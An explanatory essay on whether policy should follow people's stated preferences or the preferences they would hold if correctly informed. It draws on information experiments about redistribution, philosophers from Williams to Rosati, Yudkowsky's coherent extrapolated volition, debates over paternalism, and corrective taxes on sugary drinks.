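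*(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2024) reviews 59 studies, nearly all from Western Europe and the United States, with 185 estimates of how information affects support for redistribution. Of those estimates, 63% showed no statistically significant effect, 23% an increase in support and 14% a decrease. The researchers did not average the effects because the studies measured support in such different ways.

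Some of the 63% of corrections recorded as failures may have changed people's views, because an experiment can miss a small effect. Suppose a correction raises support for a tax from 50% to 54%, and researchers test it in many experiments, each comparing 500 informed people with 500 uninformed people. The difference between the groups must exceed about six points to be statistically significant, so only about a quarter of the experiments would find a significant difference. A count would record the other three-quarters as failures, even though the correction worked equally well every time. Averaging 20 of these experiments would give an estimate close to four points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

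A count also gives a 36-point jump the same weight as a barely detectable shift. When a study includes several policy questions without combining them into an index, Marino and colleagues count the result for each question separately, so some studies weigh more than others.

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. If information had no effect, chance alone would produce significant decreases about 2.5% of the time. The observed figure of 14% suggests that some corrections really do reduce support for redistribution, although researchers may be more likely to publish significant results. Many of these decreases make sense. Marino and colleagues describe school-funding experiments in which people who had underestimated current spending wanted a smaller increase once they learned the true amount. Combining this result with the Buenos Aires one would give an average effect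 near zero, even though information changed preferences in both cases.

### Why the effects are usually small

In the American experiment, a long, personalised lesson on inequality moved the preferred tax rate for the top 1% by about one percentage point. Most voters evidently don't choose a tax rate the way the resident in the opening example does.

Some voters hold policy views for reasons that don't depend on how unequal the country is. Grimalda and colleagues report that 35% of respondents want no redistribution, 39% want to equalise opportunities at the start of life, and 26% want to even out final outcomes. Someone like the resident who objects on principle to taxing more than a quarter of anyone's earnings has the same stated and informed preferences, at least when the fact being corrected is the top tenth's share.

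An apparent value can contain a factual belief. The same review cites an experiment by Brunetti and colleagues (2025) in which both rich and poor Americans redistributed money mainly according to how hard the poor recipient worked. Whether poor people in general work hard is partly a factual question, and information about the top 1% does not answer it. In the experiment on pay gaps, views about merit were closely related to support for redistribution, and the information did not change those views on average. A voter who ignores one correction might therefore respond to a correction of a different belief.

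Voters may also have relative aims, such as making the country somewhat more equal than it is now. In the flat-tax model from the opening example, a 25% tax with equal grants removes a quarter of the top tenth's income share above an equal 10%. If the top tenth receive 30% of income, this excess falls from 20 points to 15. If they receive 45%, it falls from 35 points to about 26. A voter who wants to close a quarter of the gap, however large it is, should therefore ask for a 25% tax whether or not she knows the top tenth's true share.

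An AI system that raised this voter's tax to 57% would be correcting a mistake that hadn't affected her choice. Relative aims fit the pay-gap results well. On average, Americans wanted chief executives to earn five times as much as workers and believed they earned 18 times as much. If five had been a fixed target, learning that the real figure was 269 should have caused an uproar. But other explanations fit too, and researchers would have to ask people about their aims again after the correction to tell them apart.

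Distrust of government is another possible reason. Kuziemko and colleagues tested this on 899 people by prompting some of them to think about lobbyists and campaign donors. The prompt lowered trust in government and support for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor. Support for the minimum wage, which employers pay, did not fall. Information about inequality also reduces trust, so it may make the same person more worried about inequality and less willing to let the government deal with it.

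The evidence that raising trust increases support for redistribution is weaker. Grimalda and colleagues cite three American experiments by Peyton (2020) and four British ones by Devine (2024) that found no increase, so distrust is unlikely to be the only reason some voters keep their policy preferences after learning about inequality. Where distrust does matter, its effect on a voter's informed preference depends on whether it is justified. If she overestimates how much money the government wastes, her informed preference may be far from what she says after learning only about inequality. If she is right about the waste, her unchanged answer may already be the informed one.

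People may also fail to see how a policy relates to a problem that worries them. In another of the American follow-ups, respondents first drew up a budget for a poor family. When they learned only how little such families have, they worried more about poverty but barely changed their policy views. A version that also explained what food stamps and the minimum wage provide increased support for both, and for public housing. The estate tax and school spending corrections likewise gave people facts about the policy itself. But Kuziemko and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuklinski and colleagues in which correcting people's wildly inaccurate beliefs about who receives welfare and how much it costs did not change their support for it.

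Outright disbelief seems to be less important. Of the 119 treatments that Marino and colleagues reviewed, only 32 were tested for whether they changed people's beliefs about the fact, but 31 of those 32 reduced the error. Inattention may be a bigger problem. About half of the people who had just read the plain text on the estate tax still chose the wrong answer. If half of the people given the facts still don't know them, an experiment will understate how far stated and informed preferences differ.

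Most treatments are also very short. In the pay-gap survey, people had to look at the information for only five seconds. More time might strengthen its effect by letting people work out what it implies for taxes, or weaken it as the first shock wears off. Among far-right respondents, the effect on questions other than tax was 0.22 standard deviations when those questions came straight after the information and 0.15 when the information came earlier in the survey, though chance could explain the difference. Fading would be hard to interpret because people may forget the figure and return to their old answers even though their informed preferences are different, or they may remember it and decide on reflection that it doesn't matter.

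Finally, a small average change can hide large changes that cancel out. Telling people their true income rank gives many of the poor a reason to want more redistribution and many of the rich a reason to want less. Marino and colleagues found that this kind of information was more likely than other kinds to push groups apart. If an AI system sets one national tax rate from average preferences, the errors caused by misperceived rank may do little harm because they offset each other. They matter more if the system has to represent each person accurately or design separate rules for rich and poor.

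### Why one corrected fact is not enough

A person's informed preference reflects all the relevant corrections, but experiments usually make only one or a few, and the researchers' choice of which to make can affect the result. Grimalda and colleagues describe an experiment by Hope and colleagues (2023) in which people supported higher taxes on the rich after seeing evidence that top tax rates have little to do with economic growth. They also describe one by Stantcheva (2021) in which a video about the economic costs of taxation had no significant effect. A voter needs both kinds of evidence to judge a tax, and researchers can't work out her informed preference by adding up her reactions to each.

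The reactions don't follow a single pattern because beliefs interact. In Alesina and colleagues' framework, each policy view depends on many perceptions, and a single piece of information can change several of them. For example, what a person concludes from low social mobility depends on whether she thinks the government could improve it.

Correcting only one of two errors can move a person further from her informed preference. Suppose a survey asks the resident how much the flat tax should rise. She wants a rate of 25% and believes the current rate is 10%, so she asks for 15 more points. The current rate is actually 45%. If she learns only that the top tenth receive 45% of income, she will want a rate of 57% and ask for 47 more points. If she also learns the current rate, she will ask for 12. Her original answer was three points away from her informed preference, and her answer after one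 correction is 35 points away.

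## Is the informed preference more truly a person's own than the stated one?

A correction experiment can show that people answer differently once they know a fact, but not that the second answer should count for more than the first. The usual argument that it should begins with a case from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), which examines what it takes to have a reason to do something. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

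Williams thinks that a man who wants gin, and wrongly believes that a bottle contains it, has no reason to drink from the bottle, although the man thinks he does. If he drinks, his friends can explain why, and the explanation will show that he acted sensibly given what he believed. But on Williams's account, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that the act will help satisfy it. Both conditions apply here. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief about its contents. His desire for gin doesn't depend on that belief, but he is wrong to think that drinking from the bottle will satisfy it.

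The resident who asked for a 25% tax made a similar mistake. She wanted a less unequal country and hoped the tax would bring it about, much as the drinker wanted gin and thought it was in the bottle. Pouring him petrol wouldn't respect him, so it seems that a ministry wouldn't respect her by giving her the 25% tax.

### From petrol to taxes

The argument has three premises:

1. People want policies largely as means to something else.
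2. A means that someone chose because of a false belief does not serve her aim.
3. Respecting a person means serving her aims.

If all three are true, policy should follow the informed preference. Each of them needs some repair.

Some people want a policy for its own sake. The resident who thinks it wrong for the state to take more than a quarter of anyone's earnings is one example, and so is someone who opposes the death penalty whatever its effect on the murder rate. Williams can accommodate such people, since he counts loyalties, commitments and ways of evaluating things among the motives that give people reasons. They don't count against following informed preferences either, since correcting a fact their views don't depend on won't change those views. But a system may mistake the resident's limit for a means to some target for the top tenth's share and raise it from 25% to 57%, a policy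 he considers immoral.

A survey could distinguish the two residents by asking whether they would still want a 25% tax if the top tenth received 45% of income. He would say yes and she would say no. Both could be wrong about what they would want, but at least they would be making the predictions themselves.

People can also be wrong about a policy they judge on principle. Suppose a woman opposes the US estate tax because she objects to taxing ordinary families when a parent dies. When she learns how few estates pay the tax, she can drop her opposition without giving up her principle.

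The second premise is too strong, because a mistaken choice doesn't always defeat the aim. Petrol is useless to someone who wants gin, but a 25% tax would still take the resident part of the way to her target. Two mistakes can also cancel out. In the flat-tax model, a voter who thinks the top tenth receive 30% and that officials waste three-quarters of the revenue would ask for a rate of 57%. If officials waste nothing, that is exactly the rate her aim requires. And a voter with a relative aim, such as closing a quarter of the gap, would choose the right rate despite her error.

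A false belief undermines a choice only if, without it, the person would have made a different choice that served her aim better. Williams's rule is similarly narrow, since he disqualifies only desires that *depend* on false beliefs, and most people with false beliefs have many desires that don't depend on them.

He is also cautious about facts a person has never considered. He says an unknown fact can give someone a reason only if it bears fairly closely and immediately on what she is doing. Otherwise, we should just say that she *would* have a reason if she knew. This matters for survey respondents who guess at the top 1%'s share because they have no view of it. They have no false belief for a designer to remove, and telling them the figure gives them a new consideration.

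Learning the truth may change the resident's aim. She might settle for leaving the top tenth with 35%, and so for a tax of 29%. The premise about respect then leaves it unclear whether the ministry must serve her old aim or her new one. Williams expects such changes, because he thinks a person can lose or gain a desire by imagining more concretely what satisfying it would involve. He remarks that these possibilities are important for politics.

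Whether the informed preference is more truly her own depends on why she changed her target. She may have named 25% because she believed the top tenth had 30% and wanted a moderate cut. In that case her target rested on the same false belief as her tax rate, and 35% expresses what she wanted all along. Or she may still think 25% would be fair, and have given up on that aim rather than corrected it after learning how far away it is. She asks for 29% either way, so a system that records only her second answer can't distinguish between having found her real aim and having discouraged her from pursuing it.

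Respect may also require leaving people's private choices alone, or giving citizens a say even when they are mistaken. The petrol case doesn't show whether it does, because the case concerns what the drinker has reason to do, not what others may do about it.

### In what sense the corrected preference is hers

It is odd to call the informed preference the person's own, since she doesn't have it yet. The resident wants a 25% tax, and 57% is only a calculation of what she would want if she knew the facts. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) builds an argument on this kind of oddity, and Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out that argument and tries to answer it.

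Enoch argues against the view that things are good for people because people want them. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were by definition whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, Enoch argues, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, her actual wants should be enough. Anyone who insists on improving her wants first seems to believe in an independent truth about her good, which the improved wants track more reliably.

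Sobel replies that there is an independent truth to get right, but it is an ordinary fact about the thing a person wants. Suppose testers want to find out which ice cream a woman likes best. They let her clear her palate between flavours so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste. They need no opinion about which flavour she ought to like. Sobel concludes that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", because a person with a false picture of something wants it as she imagines it, not as it is.

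On this reply, the resident's informed preference can be called hers in a fairly precise sense. She wants a tax that leaves the top tenth with 25% of income, and the 25% tax would not do that. As Sobel acknowledges, her stated preference is also hers, simply because she has it. Asking which is "truly" hers confuses having a preference with having one that fits what she cares about.

As Sobel explains, Donald Hubin avoids hypothetical wants by giving authority only to what a person now wants for its own sake and using facts to find the means. A ministry that followed Hubin would take a resident's current aim and calculate the tax needed to achieve it. If she abandoned her 25% target on hearing the true figure, Hubin could treat this as a sign that she had never wanted that target for its own sake. But the ministry would have to know which things she wants for their own sake, and few people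 could tell it.

### How much to idealise

Williams asks only that a desire not depend on false belief, but other philosophers and economists ask for much more. John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, begins with the principle of "preference autonomy", which holds that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good for him. Harsanyi then distinguishes a person's *manifest preferences* from his *true preferences*. Manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, including any that rest on factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned "with the greatest possible care", and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wants society to maximise the satisfaction of true preferences.

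Correcting the resident's belief about the top tenth would give her one of the relevant facts, but it would not improve her reasoning or her state of mind. Her preference would therefore still be far from a true preference in Harsanyi's sense.

Harsanyi also excludes some true preferences from social utility, namely those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed they are. He bases moral obligation on goodwill towards others, and thinks goodwill can't oblige anyone to help with cruelty. Excluding envy creates a problem for decisions about redistribution. A planner might dismiss people's dislike of inequality itself as envy, though many of them would say they care about fairness, and income statistics couldn't settle which motive they have.

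In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test instead. In what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He counts a desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. He excludes the influence of prestige, evaluative language and rewards, so that only the information can change the desire.

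Critics have objected to the test's reliance on cause and effect. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt's statement that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". The book's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* adds that this process is closer to conditioning than to deliberation, and that it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones without showing which are rational. For instance, a man who thinks high taxes unjust might find his conviction weaker after picturing hungry children every morning for a month. The result of Brandt's test is the same whether he has discovered that he never fully grasped what poverty is like or the images have simply worn him down.

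Peter Railton (1986) asked what an informed person would want her uninformed self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. In his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call this better-informed self an *ideal adviser*. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on LessWrong, shows why the difference matters. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look. Similarly, a voter who doesn't know how employers will react to a new tax may sensibly ask for a trial in one region first. Her fully informed self would see no point in a trial, so a system that copied that self's wishes would reject it, while an adviser who took her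 ignorance into account could still recommend it.

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposes that officials "launder" people's preferences before acting on them. Legal rights also prevent some ugly decisions, but they work later, by ruling out certain options however many votes they attract. Goodin would launder both mistaken and malicious preferences, but for quite different reasons.

Goodin justifies setting aside mistaken choices on the grounds that choices are a poor guide to preferences when people lack information or have no vivid sense of the alternatives. An official who sets aside such a choice does so to serve something else the same person wants. In the resident's case, the official would count her aim rather than her choice of a 25% tax.

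Malicious preferences are different. If a well-informed voter wants to keep benefits from an ethnic minority, a law that did so would give him exactly what he wants, so officials can't claim to serve his aim by ignoring him. Goodin still looks within such people's own preferences for reasons to ignore their malice. He suggests that a sadist enjoys humiliating human beings only because society recognises their dignity, and should therefore want public policy to uphold it. This is ingenious but hard to believe of actual bigots, many of whom would be delighted if the law agreed with them. Goodin has better arguments that appeal to everyone else. Citizens might all agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if others do the same, and a state that counts a degrading wish insults the people targeted, even if the wish loses the vote. These may be good reasons to ignore the voter, but they don't make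 the resulting policy any more his own.

### Two proposals for using idealised preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that, roughly, the AI would do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and more self-control. It would act only to the extent that most of these idealised people would want the same thing.

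A comment by Yudkowsky under the LessWrong post on ideal advisers describes how an AI might infer a person's informed preference. The AI observes her and builds a model that predicts her decisions. If a glass holds bleach and she thinks it holds water, an accurate model will predict that she drinks it. So the AI separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own, and runs the model again, which now predicts that she would ask for water.

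Replacing the 30% in the resident's tax formula with 45% is a small version of the same operation. It worked because her aim was a single known number. Real people don't store values and beliefs separately, and Yudkowsky expects the hard part of CEV to be getting anything coherent out of an accurate model of a messy human mind. CEV then also lets the model think for longer and perhaps modify itself, which goes beyond correcting a mistake to predicting what the person would become.

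*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) offers a procedure that governments could follow now. Its example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents preferred to spare larger groups, younger people, women and people of high status, among others.

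In CREP, researchers first screen such answers for reliability. They check that the sample represents the population, that rewording the question doesn't change the results, and that people understood the facts and had time to think. A group of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and citizens then compares the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the more weight it gets, and a preference that most reasonable theories reject is dropped even if it is popular. For example, the preference for saving women before men is dropped because utilitarians see no robust difference in the well-being at stake, and contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be, would want an equal chance for each sex. The group's recommendation then goes into the ordinary democratic process.

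Savulescu and colleagues also want to correct what people say by looking at what they do. They note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. But women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to take the test, so the two figures may describe different women. Even if the same women changed their minds, fear or pressure might explain the change just as well as a truer preference would.

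The same work contains a case in which error and prejudice are hard to separate. In one study of emergencies, people consistently chose to save someone without a disability over someone with one, even when the disability was mild. That preference looks like a value judgement, perhaps an ugly one, but it may rest partly on a factual mistake. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and that disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. Some respondents might change their answer after learning this. A designer who discards the preference as prejudice never finds out how much of it was a mistake. Correcting the mistake first would leave fewer preferences to exclude on moral grounds.

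CREP's result is the part of public opinion that remains after experts and citizens test that opinion against theories most of the public has never considered. This can produce a defensible policy, but it isn't an informed preference in the usual sense, because there may be no one who wants it, with or without the facts.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

Several philosophers attacked the more ambitious theories in the 1980s and 1990s. Sobel later summarized that he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb all doubted that anyone could accurately forecast every life open to her. Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*.

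Sobel starts from the claim that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her unfit to judge another. Someone who has had many first kisses while trying out different lives no longer knows what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone. She might avoid this by living each life in turn, losing her memory after each, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a life with the values she holds now is different from living it with the values she held then, and the procedure might well drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might decide from her superior position that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

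Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes a person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life from the inside, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character from which to choose. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that imagining such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

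Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A person who has never taken heroin can know that addicts think it is a wonderful idea without counting that as a reason to start.

These difficulties hardly affect the modest version of the informed preference, which corrects only the false beliefs that a choice depends on. The resident can learn the top tenth's share without living anyone else's life. The difficulties return when the disputed fact is what someone's life is like. A voter who thinks that families on benefits live comfortably can learn what they pay for rent and food, and those figures may change her mind. But if she has never been short of money, she may know every figure and still misjudge what it is like to worry about the rent each month.

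Sobel also points out that people's outlooks change, so a person's fully informed self at 30 may disagree with their fully informed self at 60, and it is unclear which should prevail. The modest version has this problem too, but so do stated preferences, and elections manage it by letting people vote again every few years.

The LessWrong post draws a distinction, useful to a policy designer, between defining a person's good and estimating it. A theory that defines her good as the advice of her ideal self needs that self to be possible and to give a clear answer every time, but an AI that only estimates her good can use a rougher method. The post suggests simulating several versions of a person, each of whom has lived differently, and letting them vote and bargain. No version has to hold every life in mind, which avoids the memory problems. But each would judge lives it had never led, and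 if most versions had gone mad along the way, a random selection of them would give the mad a majority of the votes.

### Vividness and the better-informed stranger

Velleman's objection is a bigger problem for the modest version. Brandt and Railton want information to be vivid, but the same fact can be presented vividly in many ways, which affect people differently. A table of child poverty rates, a photograph of one child and a mother's account of her week may all be accurate. If they lead to three different views on child benefit, the phrase "what she would want if vividly informed" doesn't identify a single view.

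Even a designer who wants only to correct a false belief, without making the fact vivid, has to choose how to present it. In the American experiment on the estate tax, the slide with the mansion moved opinion far more than the plain text did, without teaching more people the figure. That is a good reason to start with the text, but about half of its readers still got the fact wrong. If plain text doesn't correct their error, the designer needs something more striking, and then has to work out how much of any change in opinion comes from the fact.

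Rosati's other objection is that the informed self may be too different from the actual person for its preferences to matter to her. She argues that what is good for a person must connect with something that person can care about. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her ideal adviser, the informed version of herself, needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman has no empathy, the adviser's concern for her friends may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

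Sarch (2010) rejects the principle behind this objection, arguing that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information by counting a person's ideals about who to become among her current motivations. Norlin suggests that if "full information" meant everything that this person is *capable* of knowing, the adviser would be recognisably her, and Rosati might accept the result. Sobel adds that people routinely take guidance from the better informed without feeling alienated. A visitor who asks a local where to eat doesn't regard the preference she forms afterwards as someone else's.

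The resident who learns one statistic is still clearly the same person. But a designer who has corrected her belief about the top tenth may go on to correct her beliefs about social mobility, government waste, how hard poor people work and how taxes affect growth. Each correction may be sound, and she may still end up with political views that she would now find repellent. There is no obvious point at which she stops being the person whose preference the designer wanted to know.

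One safeguard is to ask the person now whether she would accept the correction. If the drinker's friends said "Suppose that were petrol", he would immediately agree that he didn't want it. He accepts the correction as his own before he knows that he needs it. In a later paper, which Sobel cites, Williams suggested that every rational agent has a general interest in being correctly informed, though Sobel doubts that this is what justifies idealising desires. Most people probably want their choices to rest on the truth, but they may want this more for some beliefs than for others. A voter could happily let a statistician correct her figure for the top tenth's income and still refuse to let anyone else revise her view of what the poor deserve, even where that view is partly factual.

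Goodin instead tests whether people approve afterwards, since they may be grateful to an official who overrode their mistake. The two tests give the same result for the drinker but can give different results for a tax, because a person who has lived under it for ten years may approve only because she is used to it.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

For Harsanyi, making a person better off means satisfying her true preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that satisfying preferences, even informed ones, is what makes a life go well. Because people make mistakes, he treats preferences as evidence about welfare, and as good evidence only when people are well informed, are trying to benefit themselves and are competent judges of what will do so.

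On this view, a misinformed voter's answer is weak evidence of what would be good for her, but the ministry doesn't have to replace it with what she would want if she knew everything. It can give her the facts and ask again, or look for other evidence, such as her health, income and life satisfaction. Hausman therefore doesn't need a fully informed self, and Sobel's puzzles about first kisses and lost memories don't arise. He does need some other account of what makes a life go well, and if an AI system's designers supply it, their values enter the policy again.

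Political preferences also often fail Hausman's test because they aren't aimed at the voter's own benefit. Suppose a surgeon supports a high tax on incomes like her own because she thinks it fair. Learning more about the income distribution won't make her vote evidence of her own welfare. A ministry that maximises a welfare formula could reasonably set her vote aside and look at how the tax would affect her life. But if the ministry had promised residents the tax they want, it couldn't reasonably do so, because her idea of fairness is part of what she wants, even though the tax will cost her money.

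## Is it paternalistic to set aside a choice that rests on a false belief?

Economists usually start from *consumer sovereignty*, the principle that a person's choices are the measure of what is good for her. If a shopper buys cola instead of water, they count the cola as better for her. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* lists this principle among four axioms that economists use to define welfare. By this principle, a ministry that gives the resident a 57% tax when she asked for 25% looks *paternalistic*, meaning that it sets aside a person's own choice for her own good.

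John Stuart Mill, a fierce critic of paternalism, allowed an exception. His *On Liberty* (1859) describes a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if crossing is only risky, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Mill similarly supports warning labels on poisons, since no buyer can wish not to know that a product is poisonous. He opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because that would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses.

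The resident resembles the man on the bridge, because she doesn't want the top tenth to keep 36% of income. But a finance ministry spends months on a budget, so it has time to warn her. It also lacks the certainty the exception requires. It may know the top tenth's share to within a few points, but it can't be nearly as sure how people would react to a 57% tax. The bridge case therefore gives the ministry good reason to tell her about her error but very little reason to replace her answer.

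Whether seizing the man counts as "soft" or "hard" paternalism depends on the definition. Many philosophers call paternalism *soft* when it interferes only with choices that aren't fully voluntary, for instance because the person doesn't know what he is doing, and *hard* when it overrides an informed, voluntary choice. Seizing the man is soft by that definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalist*, calls paternalism soft when it "preserves freedom of choice", so a warning sign is soft and seizing him is hard. A 57% tax that corrected only the resident's false belief would be soft in the philosophers' sense but hard in Sunstein's, because she can't opt out of it.

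### How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Behavioural economists have shown that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which dish is at the front of a cafeteria counter. Economists who want to judge policies by people's preferences therefore need a way to set mistakes aside.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) starts by ranking one option above another for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available. Suppose the resident picks 25% over 57% before she learns the top tenth's true share, and 57% over 25% afterwards. This rule ranks neither rate above the other. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) explains that the economist can then discard "suspect" choices, such as those people made when something impaired their ability to take in or process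 information. If the resident's false belief makes her earlier choice suspect, only her choice of 57% remains.

Bernheim describes this method as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, so it needs a choice that the resident made while properly informed. If nobody has told her the facts, the method lets the ministry discard her 25% but gives it nothing to use instead.

Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". As Infante and colleagues report, Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have avoided it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This test is close to a full-information preference and has many of the same problems. Nudges are gentler than the test because they leave other options open. A cafeteria director who moves the fruit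 to the front still leaves the cake on the counter, but people can't choose a different national tax rate for themselves.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a man would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than win $10 if a fair coin lands heads. He must think rain is more likely than not. If it rains on only one such day in five, an economist records his belief as mistaken and calculates what the man would have chosen with the right odds. The ministry has an easier task with the resident because she stated her belief.

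### A tax equal to the mistake

Some economists would correct mistakes through prices. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) use the word *internality* for harm that people do to themselves without properly taking it into account. The word is modelled on "externality", a harm to others. An unhealthy drink doesn't create an internality if the person knows the risk and enjoys the drink enough to accept it. In this theory, the tax equals the money value of the mistake, much as a pollution tax equals the damage from pollution.

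Suppose a drink costs $2 to make and sells for $2, and every buyer overvalues it by $1 because she doesn't know what the sugar does to her health. A $1 tax raises the price to $3. Anyone who thinks the drink is worth more than $3 actually gets more than $2 of value from it, so the people who keep buying are exactly those who would have bought it for $2 if they had known the truth. To set the tax, the government needs to know the size of the mistake but not anyone's tastes.

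Here are five hypothetical buyers. The government collects $2 from the tax and shares it equally, so each gets 40 cents back.

| Buyer | Thinks the drink is worth | Really worth to her | Net gain with no tax | Net gain with the tax | Net gain if told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2.20 | $1.20 | −$0.80 | $0.40 | $0 |
| Beth | $2.50 | $1.50 | −$0.50 | $0.40 | $0 |
| Cara | $2.80 | $1.80 | −$0.20 | $0.40 | $0 |
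| Dina | $3.20 | $2.20 | $0.20 | −$0.40 | $0.20 |
| Ella | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| All five | | | −$0.30 | $1.20 | $1.20 |

The tax stops Ana, Beth and Cara from buying something that costs more than it is worth to them. Dina and Ella were right to buy the drink and still buy it, but the tax leaves each of them 60 cents worse off. Mill objected to such taxes. He thought taxing alcohol purely to discourage drinking differed only in degree from banning it, and that people who could afford the higher price were being penalised for their taste. He approved of the same tax as a source of revenue, because the state has to tax something and should choose what people can best spare.

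Telling everyone the truth produces the same total gain as the tax without penalising Dina and Ella. Allcott and colleagues therefore call information the direct remedy for ignorance and see a role for taxes where information does not reach everyone.

Setting the tax is harder when buyers make different mistakes. If half of them overvalue the drink by $2 and the rest value it correctly, the average mistake is still $1. But a $1 tax is too low for the misinformed buyers, and it stops some well-informed people from buying a drink they would have enjoyed. The best single rate depends on the average mistake among people whose purchases the tax changes. If the misinformed buyers are too attached to the drink to cut back at all, the tax deters only people who value it correctly, and the best corrective tax is zero.

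Poorer Americans pay more of the tax because they consume more sugary drinks. Those with household incomes below $25,000 get about 200 calories a day from them, compared with 117 for those above $75,000. But the poor may also gain more from drinking less. *Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) estimates that the poorest households overvalue these drinks by about 1.1 cents per ounce and the richest by about 0.8. A planner who gives extra weight to the poor has to count both their larger tax bills and their larger gains. The paper puts the best US tax at 1 to 2 cents per ounce, which also covers costs that drinkers impose on others through the health system. In its model, the average household at every income level benefits.

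Those estimates of bias cover poor self-control as well as factual error. They measure how much the price would have to rise to cut purchases to the level the researchers predict for people with a nutritionist's knowledge and complete self-control. A man who knows exactly what cola does to him, but drinks more than he thinks he should, has no false belief to correct.

Experiments can test how far ignorance explains a supposed mistake. Allcott and colleagues gave some shoppers clear figures on the electricity costs of different light bulbs. This increased demand for efficient bulbs, but not by enough to justify banning the old ones. In a similar experiment, information about fuel economy had no effect on which cars people bought. Some of these buyers may not have absorbed the figures, but the results are still evidence against assuming that anyone who chooses differently from an expert must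 be misinformed.

### The case against purified preferences

Infante and colleagues call these attempts to remove mistakes *preference purification*. They think most such attempts wrongly assume that every person contains an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. The economist tries to work out what this agent would want without the distortion.

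In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then named the price at which they would sell it, typically $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Even a perfect reasoner may not prefer one option to another. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning when he follows the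 display as Joe does, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria director to discover.

This is a strong argument against assuming that a consistent preference always exists, but it doesn't show that purification never makes sense. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. It is based on structural rationality, which means, roughly, that a person's attitudes fit together. The resident's attitudes fit together now, but if she learned the true figure and kept her aim, her request for 25% would no longer fit.

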